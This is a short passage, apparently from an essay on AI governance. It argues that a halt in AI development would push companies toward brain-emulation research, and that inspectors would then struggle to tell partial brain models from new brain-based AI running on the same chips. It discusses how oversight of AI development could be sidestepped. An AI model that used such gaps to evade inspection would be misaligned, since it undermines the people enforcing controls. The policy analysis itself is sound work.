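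The danger would be greatest during a halt in AI development, when emulation might otherwise be most useful. Companies barred from improving ordinary AI would have a strong reason to fund brain research and use the findings. Inspectors would then have to tell a partial model of a human brain from a new kind of AI based on one, even though both might run on the same chips and share much of their code.
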